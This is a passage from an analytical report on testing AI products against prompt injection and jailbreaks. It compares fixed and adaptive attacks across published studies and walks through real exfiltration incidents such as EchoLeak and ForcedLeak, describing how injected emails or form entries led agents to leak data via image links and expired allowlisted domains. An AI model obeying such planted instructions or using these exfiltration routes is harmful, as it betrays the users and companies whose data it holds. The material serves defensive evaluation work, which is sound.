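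Another answer is to replace the attacks regularly. Dziemian announced plans to update Gray Swan's benchmark every quarter through new competitions, and the company has kept to this so far. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI developer that uses the benchmark, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. However, a new round helps the public only if the organisers publish some of the new attacks. If they again release only the ones that fail on closed models, the bank's newer dataset will have the same weakness.

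*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates new attack prompts. It starts with 200 HarmBench requests and uses existing attack methods on four small open-weight models to create a large pool of prompts. The most effective version counts how many of the four models each prompt breaks and keeps the 500 with the highest counts. Zhang and colleagues expected that a prompt that broke several models would probably break others too.

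To test this, they calculated the average attack success rate over a set M of models that had played no part in building the benchmark B:

Eff(B; M) = (1/|M|) · Σ ASR(m; B), summed over every model m in M

On ten such models, the average was 81.8%, compared with 18.4% for the original HarmBench requests. That comparison favors the new method because the original requests don't use a jailbreak. WildJailbreaks, an existing public set of attack prompts, reached 63.2%. Prompts picked at random from Zhang and colleagues' pool reached 53.1%, so choosing prompts by their success on the four small models added about 29 points.

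Zhang and colleagues then tested the prompts on 13 held-out models, including larger models, newer ones and OpenAI's o1. On ten of the 13, the prompts had a higher success rate than their average on the four small models. The researchers state that the rate was above 60% for every model, but one of their tables lists a rate of only 7% for a specially hardened version of Llama 3.

They also built a second benchmark that shared no prompts with the first. It ranked the ten models very similarly, with only four of the 45 pairs of models changing places (a rank correlation of 0.822). So a publisher could replace every prompt and still get roughly the same ranking, although the success rates might not be comparable between editions.

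New prompts help when a model has learned to refuse particular phrases or when a developer has blocked one version of an attack. They help much less if the developer has made the model resist the whole method, because the program relies on attack methods that are already public. The program also can't find a harm missing from its starting list. Zhang and colleagues say their method does not replace red teaming.

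### What an old attack can still reveal

As a published attack gets older, its failure becomes weaker evidence that a model is secure, though its success still proves that the model has a flaw. If a jailbreak from 2023 fails against a bank's assistant today, the assistant may be secure, or it may only have learned to refuse that particular prompt.

A simple calculation shows how quickly a clean result loses its value. Let p be the bank's estimate, before the scan, of the chance that its assistant has a serious weakness to jailbreaks. Let d be the chance that the dataset would expose such a weakness if there was one. After a scan that finds nothing, the bank's new estimate should be

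p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the bank starts with p at 50%. If the dataset would expose a weakness 90% of the time (d = 90%), a clean scan lowers the bank's estimate to about 9%. If d has fallen to 30%, the estimate falls only to 41%, and if d has fallen to 5%, only to 49%. These values of d are invented, and nobody has measured the real one for a typical dataset. But patches and learned phrases can reduce d without making a new attack any less likely to succeed.

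An old attack that still works can be more worrying than a new one, because anyone can copy it from the internet and the model's developer has had plenty of time to defend against it. The original HarmBench requests succeeded against Grok 4 36% of the time about two years after they were published, which is a serious result even though the requests are blunt and well known.

An old attack can also help the bank find the source of a flaw. Suppose the bank builds its assistant on one of the closed models that resisted all 95 of Gray Swan's published attacks, but one of those attacks works on the assistant. The engineers should first check whether they are using the same version of the model that Gray Swan tested. If they are, the most likely explanation is that the bank's instructions, tools or settings have weakened the model's resistance.

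## Fixed attacks compared with attackers who adapt to the target

Even a new published attack can miss a flaw, because it was not designed for the product under test. A real attacker who gets a refusal from the bank's assistant can study the refusal, change the attack and try again. Researchers have found that attackers who adapt this way often find far more flaws than a fixed list of attacks does.

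### How an attacker adapts

An adaptive attacker repeats four steps: propose an attack, observe the result, score it by how close it came to the goal, and revise the best attempts. Nasr and colleagues use nearly the same steps to describe attacks by people, search programs and trained attack models.

Their own search program looks for prompt injections. One language model writes several versions of the hidden text. The program puts each version where the agent will read it, runs the agent, and has a second model rate the outcome from 1 to 10. It then shows the first model a selection of earlier attempts, with their ratings and the agent's responses, and asks for better ones. Even if most early attempts fail, the ratings show which came closest to working.

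An adaptive attacker usually gets more tries than a fixed list contains, so a higher success rate doesn't by itself prove that adapting helped. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of adapting with the number of tries kept equal. A language model tried to make one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models break its developer's instructions, either through independent attempts or by revising its attempts after seeing earlier results. Revising succeeded more often, especially when the number of tries was large. The researchers work at OpenAI and used an internal attacking model, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly.

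### Twelve defences that had looked secure

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. The researchers attacked each defence with the adaptive method that seemed most likely to work, and against most defences they succeeded more than 90% of the time. They checked the successes by hand, because an attacking model can learn to earn a high score without achieving the goal.

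Three of the defences add to the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that its developers optimised to prevent jailbreaks. The fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo, a public test environment for agents, had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The search program succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against RPO, the team trained an attacking model by rewarding it for attacks that scored well, and it succeeded 98% of the time.

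Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. The search program raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo from a reported 2% to 96%. The team's trained attacker beat the other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, every time. Four more are filters designed to detect attacks. The search program beat three of them at least 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

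The remaining two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. On one model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about it, and 95% of the time when the attacking model had a full description.

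The study's most striking result, the rise in attack success from 1% to more than 95%, depends on the model behind the defence. The table shows success rates on AgentDojo for two models. The fixed attack is a single standard template, and the adaptive attack is the search program with up to 800 tries per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
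|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The 1% under the fixed attack came from a third model, a version of Llama 3.3 already trained with MetaSecAlign, with Spotlighting added. Its attack success rate rose to 99% under the search. Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting started at 28%, so the fixed attack alone would have exposed the problem.

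The results for GPT-5 Mini are more worrying for anyone who relies on fixed attacks. The fixed attack never worked on this model, with or without a defence, while the adaptive attack worked in 47% to 81% of scenarios. A company that ran only the fixed attack would have seen eight perfect scores and could not have learned from them that the model needed a defence or which defence was best.

The comparison slightly understates what fixed attacks can do, because it used a single template and a long public list would probably have found more. The search also had many more tries, though it usually needed few of them. It took a median of 14 tries in the scenarios where it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, and about 74 in those where it beat GPT-5 Mini with the same defence.

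On a quick reading of the successful attacks, Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy that was completely new to the research literature or the internet. The program had tried known encodings, languages, formats and disguises until something worked on the target. A public tool that revises its attacks could therefore do some of the same work, even without secret techniques.

Adaptive attacks also have limits. The team left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injection that arrives after the planning can't add a new action, so the attack could not have succeeded in most of the scenarios. These designs suit only some tasks, but if the bank can build its assistant so that a merchant's message never triggers a refund, it doesn't have to rely on the model to resist a persuasive message.

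### People compared with a search program

The same study included an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. They beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

In 29 scenarios, both the participants and the search program attacked the same model with the same defence. The search program succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, and at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. This is weaker evidence for hiring people than it looks, because the effort was very unequal. A scenario could have several hundred participants, while the search program had one run of up to 800 tries at each. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have improved the program's result considerably.

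For a company that might hire one or two testers, the individual results are more useful. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search program, and the other two did worse than the program. Three volunteers are a small sample, and they did not put equal effort into every scenario. The results suggest that a large crowd can find attacks that one automated search misses, but they do not show that a typical hired expert would.

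Automated attackers have improved since then. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that an attacking model succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 on a copy of a later competition, compared with 13% for human participants. These are OpenAI's figures for its own system.

### Attacks written for one model

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared fixed and tailored attacks in a way that avoids some of these problems. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests with AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich developed. AgentDojo simulates four settings where an agent might work: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. The agent has simulated tools in each setting.

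In every AgentDojo scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the data the agent reads while doing it contains an instruction to do a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task, whatever its reply says.

CAISI tested an agent that ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024 that was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then had a red team write new attacks for this model. The red team developed them on a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

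Testing on different tasks matters because the red team could not adjust an attack to each scored scenario. The new attack was also fixed by then, and like the old one, it apparently had only one try per scenario. The rise from 11% to 81% is therefore good evidence that writing attacks for a specific model makes them much more effective. The model is two years old, though, so neither figure is a guide to how often attacks succeed on current models.

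The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, including the bank. CAISI concludes that real attackers may succeed without detailed information about the target environment. This is encouraging for shared testing because, if much of the benefit comes from adapting an attack to the model, one team could do that work for every company that uses the same model.

In a separate test, CAISI measured what an attacker gains by repeating an attack, using five malicious tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on the first try and 80% of the time when the attacker had 25 tries. If every attack had an independent 57% chance on each try, nearly all of them would have worked at least once in 25. The remaining 20% must have come from attacks that had little or no chance however often CAISI repeated them, so an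 attacker would need to revise them.

CAISI also found that the attacks behind the 57% average differed widely. Running a malicious program had a high success rate and could let an attacker do almost anything on the user's computer. Stealing a large amount of data worked less often but would do far more damage than sending an unwanted email. The bank should likewise look at refunds separately.

### A smaller gap on hardened agents

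More recent results suggest that training can narrow the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks without closing it. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology trained small models to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf injections succeeded on AgentDojo less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10% of 40 scenarios.

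These figures don't measure the gap exactly, because the researchers chose the 40 scenarios as known weak spots. But 10% is far below the rates in *The Attacker Moves Second*, so adaptive attackers do not always succeed.

The same experiments show that one automated adaptive tool can find more successful attacks than another and still be less useful for training a defence. PISmith produced 7,132 successful attacks on a small model, and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each set and then attacked both versions in new ways. At worst, 19 of 40 attacks succeeded against the version trained on PISmith's attacks and 11 against the other. PISmith's set produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried.

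They blame this partly on repetition. When a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it with different wording, so it can adapt to the target and still explore only a small part of what might go wrong. If a testing firm tells the bank that it found thousands of successful attacks, the bank should ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

### What the Gray Swan competition found

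Much of the evidence on attacks against current agents comes from Gray Swan's competition, which supplied the 95 published attacks that fail on closed models. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply.

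Participants broke every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not directly comparable with the 69% and 81% in the earlier studies, because every failed draft counts as an attempt. A participant who succeeded on the two-hundredth try would have a success rate of 0.5%. Measured by scenario, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

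The number of successful attacks also rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants were not running out of ideas. In the competition, however, they could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they wanted it to take. A real attacker would often have to guess both.

### Why some attacks carry over to other models

In Gray Swan's reruns, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 carried over best to other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next most robust model, also carried over, working on the other models 12% to 69% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

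The researchers suggest that an attack can beat a well-trained model only by exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. Simpler attacks may beat only models with weak training. The evidence is limited because only 44 of the attacks came from Claude Opus 4.5. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on others, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

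Some attacks needed hardly any adaptation. One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes, and one participant wrote every version of it. Of the successful attacks, 16% also worked on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that was not in the competition, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These results support sharing attacks. If the bank's assistant runs on a fairly weak model, attacks that beat a stronger model could expose many of its flaws without the bank having to invent any attacks itself. The most valuable attacks are not public, but Gray Swan offers to run its full benchmark for others on request. Shared attacks are much less useful if the bank uses one of the most robust models, because few attacks from weaker models work on it.

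When Gray Swan reran previously successful attacks on the same models, many failed. The bank should therefore try each shared attack more than once.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents red-teaming competitions as a way to keep up with attackers, particularly now that models increasingly resist known static attacks. The results can then improve shared tests. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI risks, with benchmarks that draw on its competitions. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists some of the results, including that prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A bank choosing between these two models for an agent could tell which was riskier without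 a custom test.

### Attacks that develop over a conversation

An attacker can also adapt within a single conversation. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study from Scale AI, was an early attempt to measure the effect. Experienced red teamers attacked four defences built on a small Llama 3 model, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each red teamer had up to 30 minutes per request, and a second or third person sometimes tried again.

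On three of the defences, the human red teamers succeeded 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points more often than six automated attacks combined. They needed more than one message for about 92% of their successes. A successful jailbreak took an average of about 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the defence. The fourth defence, CYGNET, had resisted every automated attack in its developers' tests, but the red teamers beat it 70.4% of the time. Automated attacks had broken another defence, RR, more easily than CYGNET, but the red teamers had more success against CYGNET, so the automated results would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

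The study doesn't isolate the effect of adapting, because some of the automated attacks also revised their prompts. The people also had the advantages of human skill and a longer conversation, while the automated attacks used a single message. Li and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof that human testing is superior, and they note that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks.

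They published 537 of the successful conversations, but these would lose some of their effectiveness if a scanner replayed them. The red teamers wrote each message in response to the model's last reply, and another model may reply differently.

A newer test by Cisco, which sells AI security products, found that spreading an attack over several messages can still raise its success rate. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, single-message attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time across 15 models, compared with 7.89% to 88.30% for attacks over several messages. The rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

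Three Amazon models were more vulnerable to single messages than to longer conversations. For one of them, the attack success rate fell from 64.9% with single messages to 30.9% in conversations. The models also ranked differently on the two tests, so a bank that picked a model by its single-message score could end up with a poor choice for an assistant that holds conversations with customers.

### Whether most attackers only copy

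Most of these studies gave skilled people or powerful programs plenty of time to find attacks. A company might reasonably object that it will never face such attackers. If the people who attack its product mostly copy attacks from the internet, a list of those attacks is a realistic test.

Some evidence supports this view. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected systems for hidden instructions to AI models. The search found about 15,400 confirmed injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. In tests on 13 models summarising web pages, the models complied with injections at most 8% of the time, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when they could see the page's structure.

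However, the researchers found these injections by searching for 3,963 known phrases and variations on them. This method is good at finding copies but would have missed attacks in new wording, so the share of copies among all injections could be much lower than 95%. Many of the instructions were also not attempts at theft. Site owners wrote most of the instructions in the main web collection, often to protect content or identify AI bots. People trying to steal money from a bank may behave differently.

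Copied attacks can also be dangerous. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) tested known prompt-injection templates. The 20 most effective succeeded in 5% to 15% of runs, and several of them had been public since at least 2023. A fixed list that includes such templates is a sensible way to test defenses against people who copy them.

The objection is weaker where it assumes that only well-funded experts adapt. The search program often needed a few dozen tries, and Scale's red teamers needed about 15 minutes. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalled in an interview for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that the best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. He thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

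Fredrikson also says that models have become much more robust and that attacking agents now requires more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. This helps companies that use the strongest models. But Gray Swan's results show that one person's template can work on many products. Someone with no skill can then copy it, possibly before it appears in any public dataset.

An attacker also needs feedback to adapt. A merchant who hides an instruction in a payment reference can't normally see how the assistant responds to a customer. But a thief could open an account, send a payment to it and ask the assistant about the transaction. The bank can make this harder by limiting repeated attempts and watching for accounts that seem to be testing attacks.

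### How much a few adaptive attackers matter

Even if nearly everyone copies, the few who adapt may cause a large share of the harm. Let f be the share of attackers who adapt, a their chance of success, and s the chance for an attacker who copies. The share of successful attackers who adapted is

f·a / (f·a + (1 − f)·s)

Suppose one attacker in 100 adapts. If copied attacks succeed 1% of the time and adaptive ones 95% of the time, as in the most extreme results for Spotlighting, about half of the successful attackers are adaptive. If the rates are 0.5% and 10%, about 17% of them are. The one-in-100 figure is invented, and the success rates come from tests that gave attackers different numbers of tries. The calculation also gives every success equal weight, although a skilled thief would probably go after larger sums than someone experimenting with a copied prompt.

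A fixed test can measure the risk from copied attacks if it uses the attacks people are copying and runs each one through the deployed product several times. The bank would need to update the list as new attacks spread, and include any attacks it can obtain that have worked against stronger models. This may be enough for an assistant that only summarises public web pages, where an injection could at worst produce a misleading summary that someone will check.

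For an assistant that issues refunds, the bank would need to know that adaptive attackers are rare or can't gain much. It could limit the gain by setting a low cap on automatic refunds or having an employee approve each refund. Without such limits, a thief who gets paid for every success has good reason to keep revising the attack.

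## Flaws that depend on the deployed system

Many serious flaws belong to the product rather than the underlying model. They appear only when the model is combined with particular data, tools, permissions, filters, users and business rules, such as the bank's cap on refunds. Someone compiling a public dataset can't know how a given company has combined them. AgentDojo includes a simulated bank, but its designers chose the tools and data in it, so it lacks whatever mistakes a real bank has made in its own set-up.

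### What Microsoft learned from testing whole products

Microsoft's AI red team has tested more than 100 generative AI products since 2018. Its whitepaper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, draws eight lessons from that work. The first is to understand what a system can do and where people use it. Another is that red teaming is different from safety benchmarking, because a red team attacks the whole system while a benchmark usually scores a model. A red team can also follow up anything odd it notices in the product, whereas a benchmark only covers harms that someone thought of and wrote questions for beforehand.

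In one of the whitepaper's five case studies, testers put instructions in a picture to jailbreak a model that accepts images. In another, they examined how criminals could use a language model to automate scams. In two more, they examined how a chatbot responds to a user in distress and whether an image generator shows gender bias. The fifth concerned a video-processing application that relied on an outdated piece of ordinary software. An attacker could upload a specially made video to reach systems inside the company's network. No jailbreak dataset would have exposed that flaw, because the attack didn't depend on what the model said.

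Microsoft publishes a shared tool of its own, PyRIT, and one of the eight lessons is that automation helps testers cover more of the risks. But it also considers human testers crucial. The whitepaper describes experience with one company's products and doesn't measure how many of the red team's findings a stock scan would have missed. Flaws that outside researchers have found in well-known products give a better idea of what such a scan can and can't detect.

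### Untrusted data in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security showed that they could steal this material by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions. It put confidential details into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sent them out when it tried to load the image.

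Microsoft had a defence at each stage. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy blocked images from unapproved sites. The classifier failed because the email read like normal business correspondence. The link filter missed some ways of writing a link, and one of the approved sites was a Microsoft service that fetched outside content on request. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that after the first two failures, an employee would still have had to click a link. The approved service made the theft automatic. Much of the danger therefore came from how the parts worked together.

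Aim's co-founder told Fortune (2025) that his team spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot to find that combination. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both scores are general and don't account for what a particular company keeps in its mailboxes, which the company would have to assess itself.

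### A filter with an expired entry

Salesforce's Agentforce runs AI agents that work with a company's customer records. Many companies have a web form where potential customers leave their details, and Salesforce stores each entry as a sales lead. Noma Security, which discovered the flaw known as ForcedLeak, put hidden instructions into such a form, and an agent obeyed them when it later processed the entry. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4.

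Salesforce allowed the agent's output to load images from a list of approved sites. The software developer Simon Willison explains that the list still contained an expired domain. Noma registered the domain and received customer data on its own server. Salesforce then recovered the domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, stopped its agents from sending output to addresses outside a list of trusted ones.

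This way out opened when a registration lapsed, which can happen without any change to the model, its instructions or the attacks in circulation. A company that reran its scanner after every product change would have had no reason to run it that day. To find the flaw, someone had to read the list and check who owned each entry.

### A service shared between ChatGPT accounts

ChatGPT runs each user's code in a container, an isolated environment that can't communicate directly with other users' containers. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how Check Point Research got around this isolation. All the containers could download software packages through one internal service, which also let them attach notes to its entries. Check Point's researchers wrote a note from one account's container and read it from another's.

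An attacker could therefore leave instructions in the service and then get a victim to open a shared conversation that told ChatGPT to look there. In the demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved email from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it where the attacker could collect it, while answering the victim's question normally. OpenAI has since blocked this method. The flaw was more dangerous for some users than others, because how much an attacker could have taken depended on which applications the victim had connected.

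### Permissions in Google's chatbot platform

A deployed system can be compromised even when its model behaves correctly. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) reports a flaw that the security company Varonis found in Dialogflow CX, Google Cloud's platform for building chatbots. Anyone with basic permissions could add malicious code to a chatbot. The code ran with excessive privileges in an environment that all the chatbots in a project shared. An attacker could therefore have used one compromised chatbot to take control of the others and access their chat logs and credentials. Google fixed the problem between April and June 2026.

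This means a harmless-looking product may need more than a quick scan. For example, if an assistant that only recites branch opening hours runs in the same environment as the refund assistant, a contractor who can edit the first may be able to take over the second.

### How much of this a generic scan could have tested

The table separates the parts of each flaw that a stock scan could have tested from those it would have missed. These judgements are based on how scanners work, and nobody tested them at the time. In the ChatGPT case, though, TechRadar describes the injection as "off-the-shelf" once the attacker has a way to deliver it.

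| Flaw | Within reach of a generic scan | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Whether the model obeys instructions in a document and writes private data into a link | The route through the mailbox and the gaps in Microsoft's own filters |
| ForcedLeak | Whether the agent obeys instructions in a form entry | The expired domain on the approved list |
| ChatGPT | Whether the model follows planted instructions that it reads | The storage that separate accounts could share |
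| Dialogflow CX | Nothing, because the attack needed no prompt | The shared environment and its excessive privileges |

In the first three cases, a scan could have shown that the model sometimes follows instructions written by an outsider. That would have been a fair warning, but it wouldn't have distinguished these products from any others, because participants in Gray Swan's competition got every model they attacked to do the same. The owners needed to know what an outsider could reach and how the data could get out. A benchmark that scores one text reply at a time, as MLCommons' does, can't show either.

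These four cases show that some of the most damaging flaws lie outside the model. They can't tell us what share of all flaws depend on the deployed system, because security companies publicise their most impressive discoveries, while few of the flaws that scanners find are published.

### Users and business rules

The same reply can be right for one user and harmful for another. Scale Labs illustrates this with 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an authorised contest in which students defend computer networks. Defenders often need to scan for weaknesses or take apart an attacker's software, and their requests so closely resemble an attacker's that a model can rarely distinguish them from a single prompt. A public dataset has to give each request one label for everybody, but a company whose product serves only its own security staff should treat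 many refusals as failures, while a company with a public chatbot might want the same requests refused.

Business rules cause a similar difficulty. Suppose the bank's assistant may approve refunds below $100 on its own. A customer who wants $270 back for one purchase asks for three refunds of $90, a day apart, and gives a different reason each time. As with a refund made after the 60-day limit, no single reply looks wrong, but the bank has refunded $270 that an employee should have reviewed.

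A person who knew only about language models might not think of this test, but someone from the bank's fraud department probably would, because criminals have long split payments to stay under limits. The judge also has to add up refunds over several days, which a judge that reads only one conversation can't do. CAISI's testers faced a smaller version of the problem when they added their own malicious tasks to AgentDojo.

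### What experts in a field add

Scale AI, a company that sells adversarial testing, tested six models for cyber misuse in September 2026 (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). The test used 1,849 single-message prompts, written by people, that covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the replies and counted a violation when a reply was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

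The worst result was 44%, for an open-weight model. Every closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. The 44% is one model's result, so it doesn't show that open-weight models are typically this permissive. The judge's false alarms could account for the smallest figures, but no plausible error rate could explain the gap between 44% and 1%. A company that builds its product on an open-weight model may need to add protections that a closed model's developer would have supplied.

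This part of Scale's work resembles a public benchmark because it sends models a fixed list of single messages and uses software to score the replies. Expertise matters more in the scoring rules. Graders rate how harmful each request is before they see the reply, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets an explanation of an attack must still write the program and find a target, while one who gets a working program only has to find a target.

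The two ratings together determine how serious the finding is. Scale records a medium finding if a user asks for help checking their own code and gets a working attack tool, but a critical finding if the user named a victim. The graders also score the whole conversation, so three harmless-looking answers that together form a working tool count as providing one. Scale writes four versions of the same topic to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises, which also reveals models that refuse legitimate work.

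Oathout and colleagues recommend going further and testing the model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, then having cyber experts judge whether what it built is dangerous. This is sensible because a general judge can see that a reply contains code but may not be able to tell whether the code would work against a real system or how much an attacker would have to change. However, Scale profits from this advice, and its published percentages don't measure what the experts add, because they come from single messages and an automated judge.

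*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, independently supports testing models as agents. RAND researchers gave people hacking exercises and up to eight hours to solve them. Most novices failed the harder exercises, and even people with some technical background found them very difficult, although participants could consult the best chatbots of August 2025. People with no expertise can now solve all the exercises using coding agents. The models have also improved since then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using an agent. Even so, a company that tested only chat replies could badly underestimate what its product lets a novice do.

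Free software can collect much of the evidence for these tests. Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Coding Agents* recommends recording commands and changed files, planting dummy secrets to see whether they leak, and distinguishing a bad decision by the model from a failure of the software meant to contain it. Testers can then establish without an expert that an agent read a secret or altered a protected file, though an expert is still useful for deciding whether a program the agent wrote could harm anyone.

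The same should be true in other specialised fields. A pharmacist would notice if a fluent medical reply recommended ten times the correct dose, but a general judge might not. Microsoft's whitepaper makes this argument about medicine and about languages and cultures that the testers don't know well. This is a reason to involve such experts, but it doesn't show how many more flaws they find.

### New flaws in known classes

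Many product-specific flaws are new instances of a known class, so shared knowledge may still help find them. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He calls the general pattern the "lethal trifecta": a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and can send data out. Any system with all three is at risk, whatever its other features.

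EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and the ChatGPT flaw all fit this description, as does ShadowLeak, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* places in the same class as EchoLeak. In ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's research agent search the user's inbox and send what it found to an attacker's website. The attack succeeded in every controlled test. Because the data left from OpenAI's servers, the user's employer might have seen no trace of it. In another example, a single crafted link made Atlassian's Rovo assistant leak company data (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*).

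The best evidence for the objection is that the same products keep having the same kind of flaw. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a second attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that could steal emails and login codes after one click. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three more, which the team behind EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, announced in December 2026. Agentforce had a similar history. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (OECD, 2026) records another leak through public forms in April 2026, and *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports more flaws in September. A tester who knew only the general pattern in 2025 would have been looking in the right places.

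However, Microsoft already knew the pattern from studying and repairing EchoLeak, and the later flaws still reached its customers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the 2026 attacks got data out in three new ways: through Bing, a background service that processed documents, and a code sandbox that was supposed to have no network access. A tester with a general description knows to look for ways to get data out, but only someone who has studied the product can list the ones it has.

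A stock prompt might also have failed at the first step. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* quotes the researchers as saying Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement. A scan that used only the direct version would have found nothing wrong, although the product had three serious flaws.

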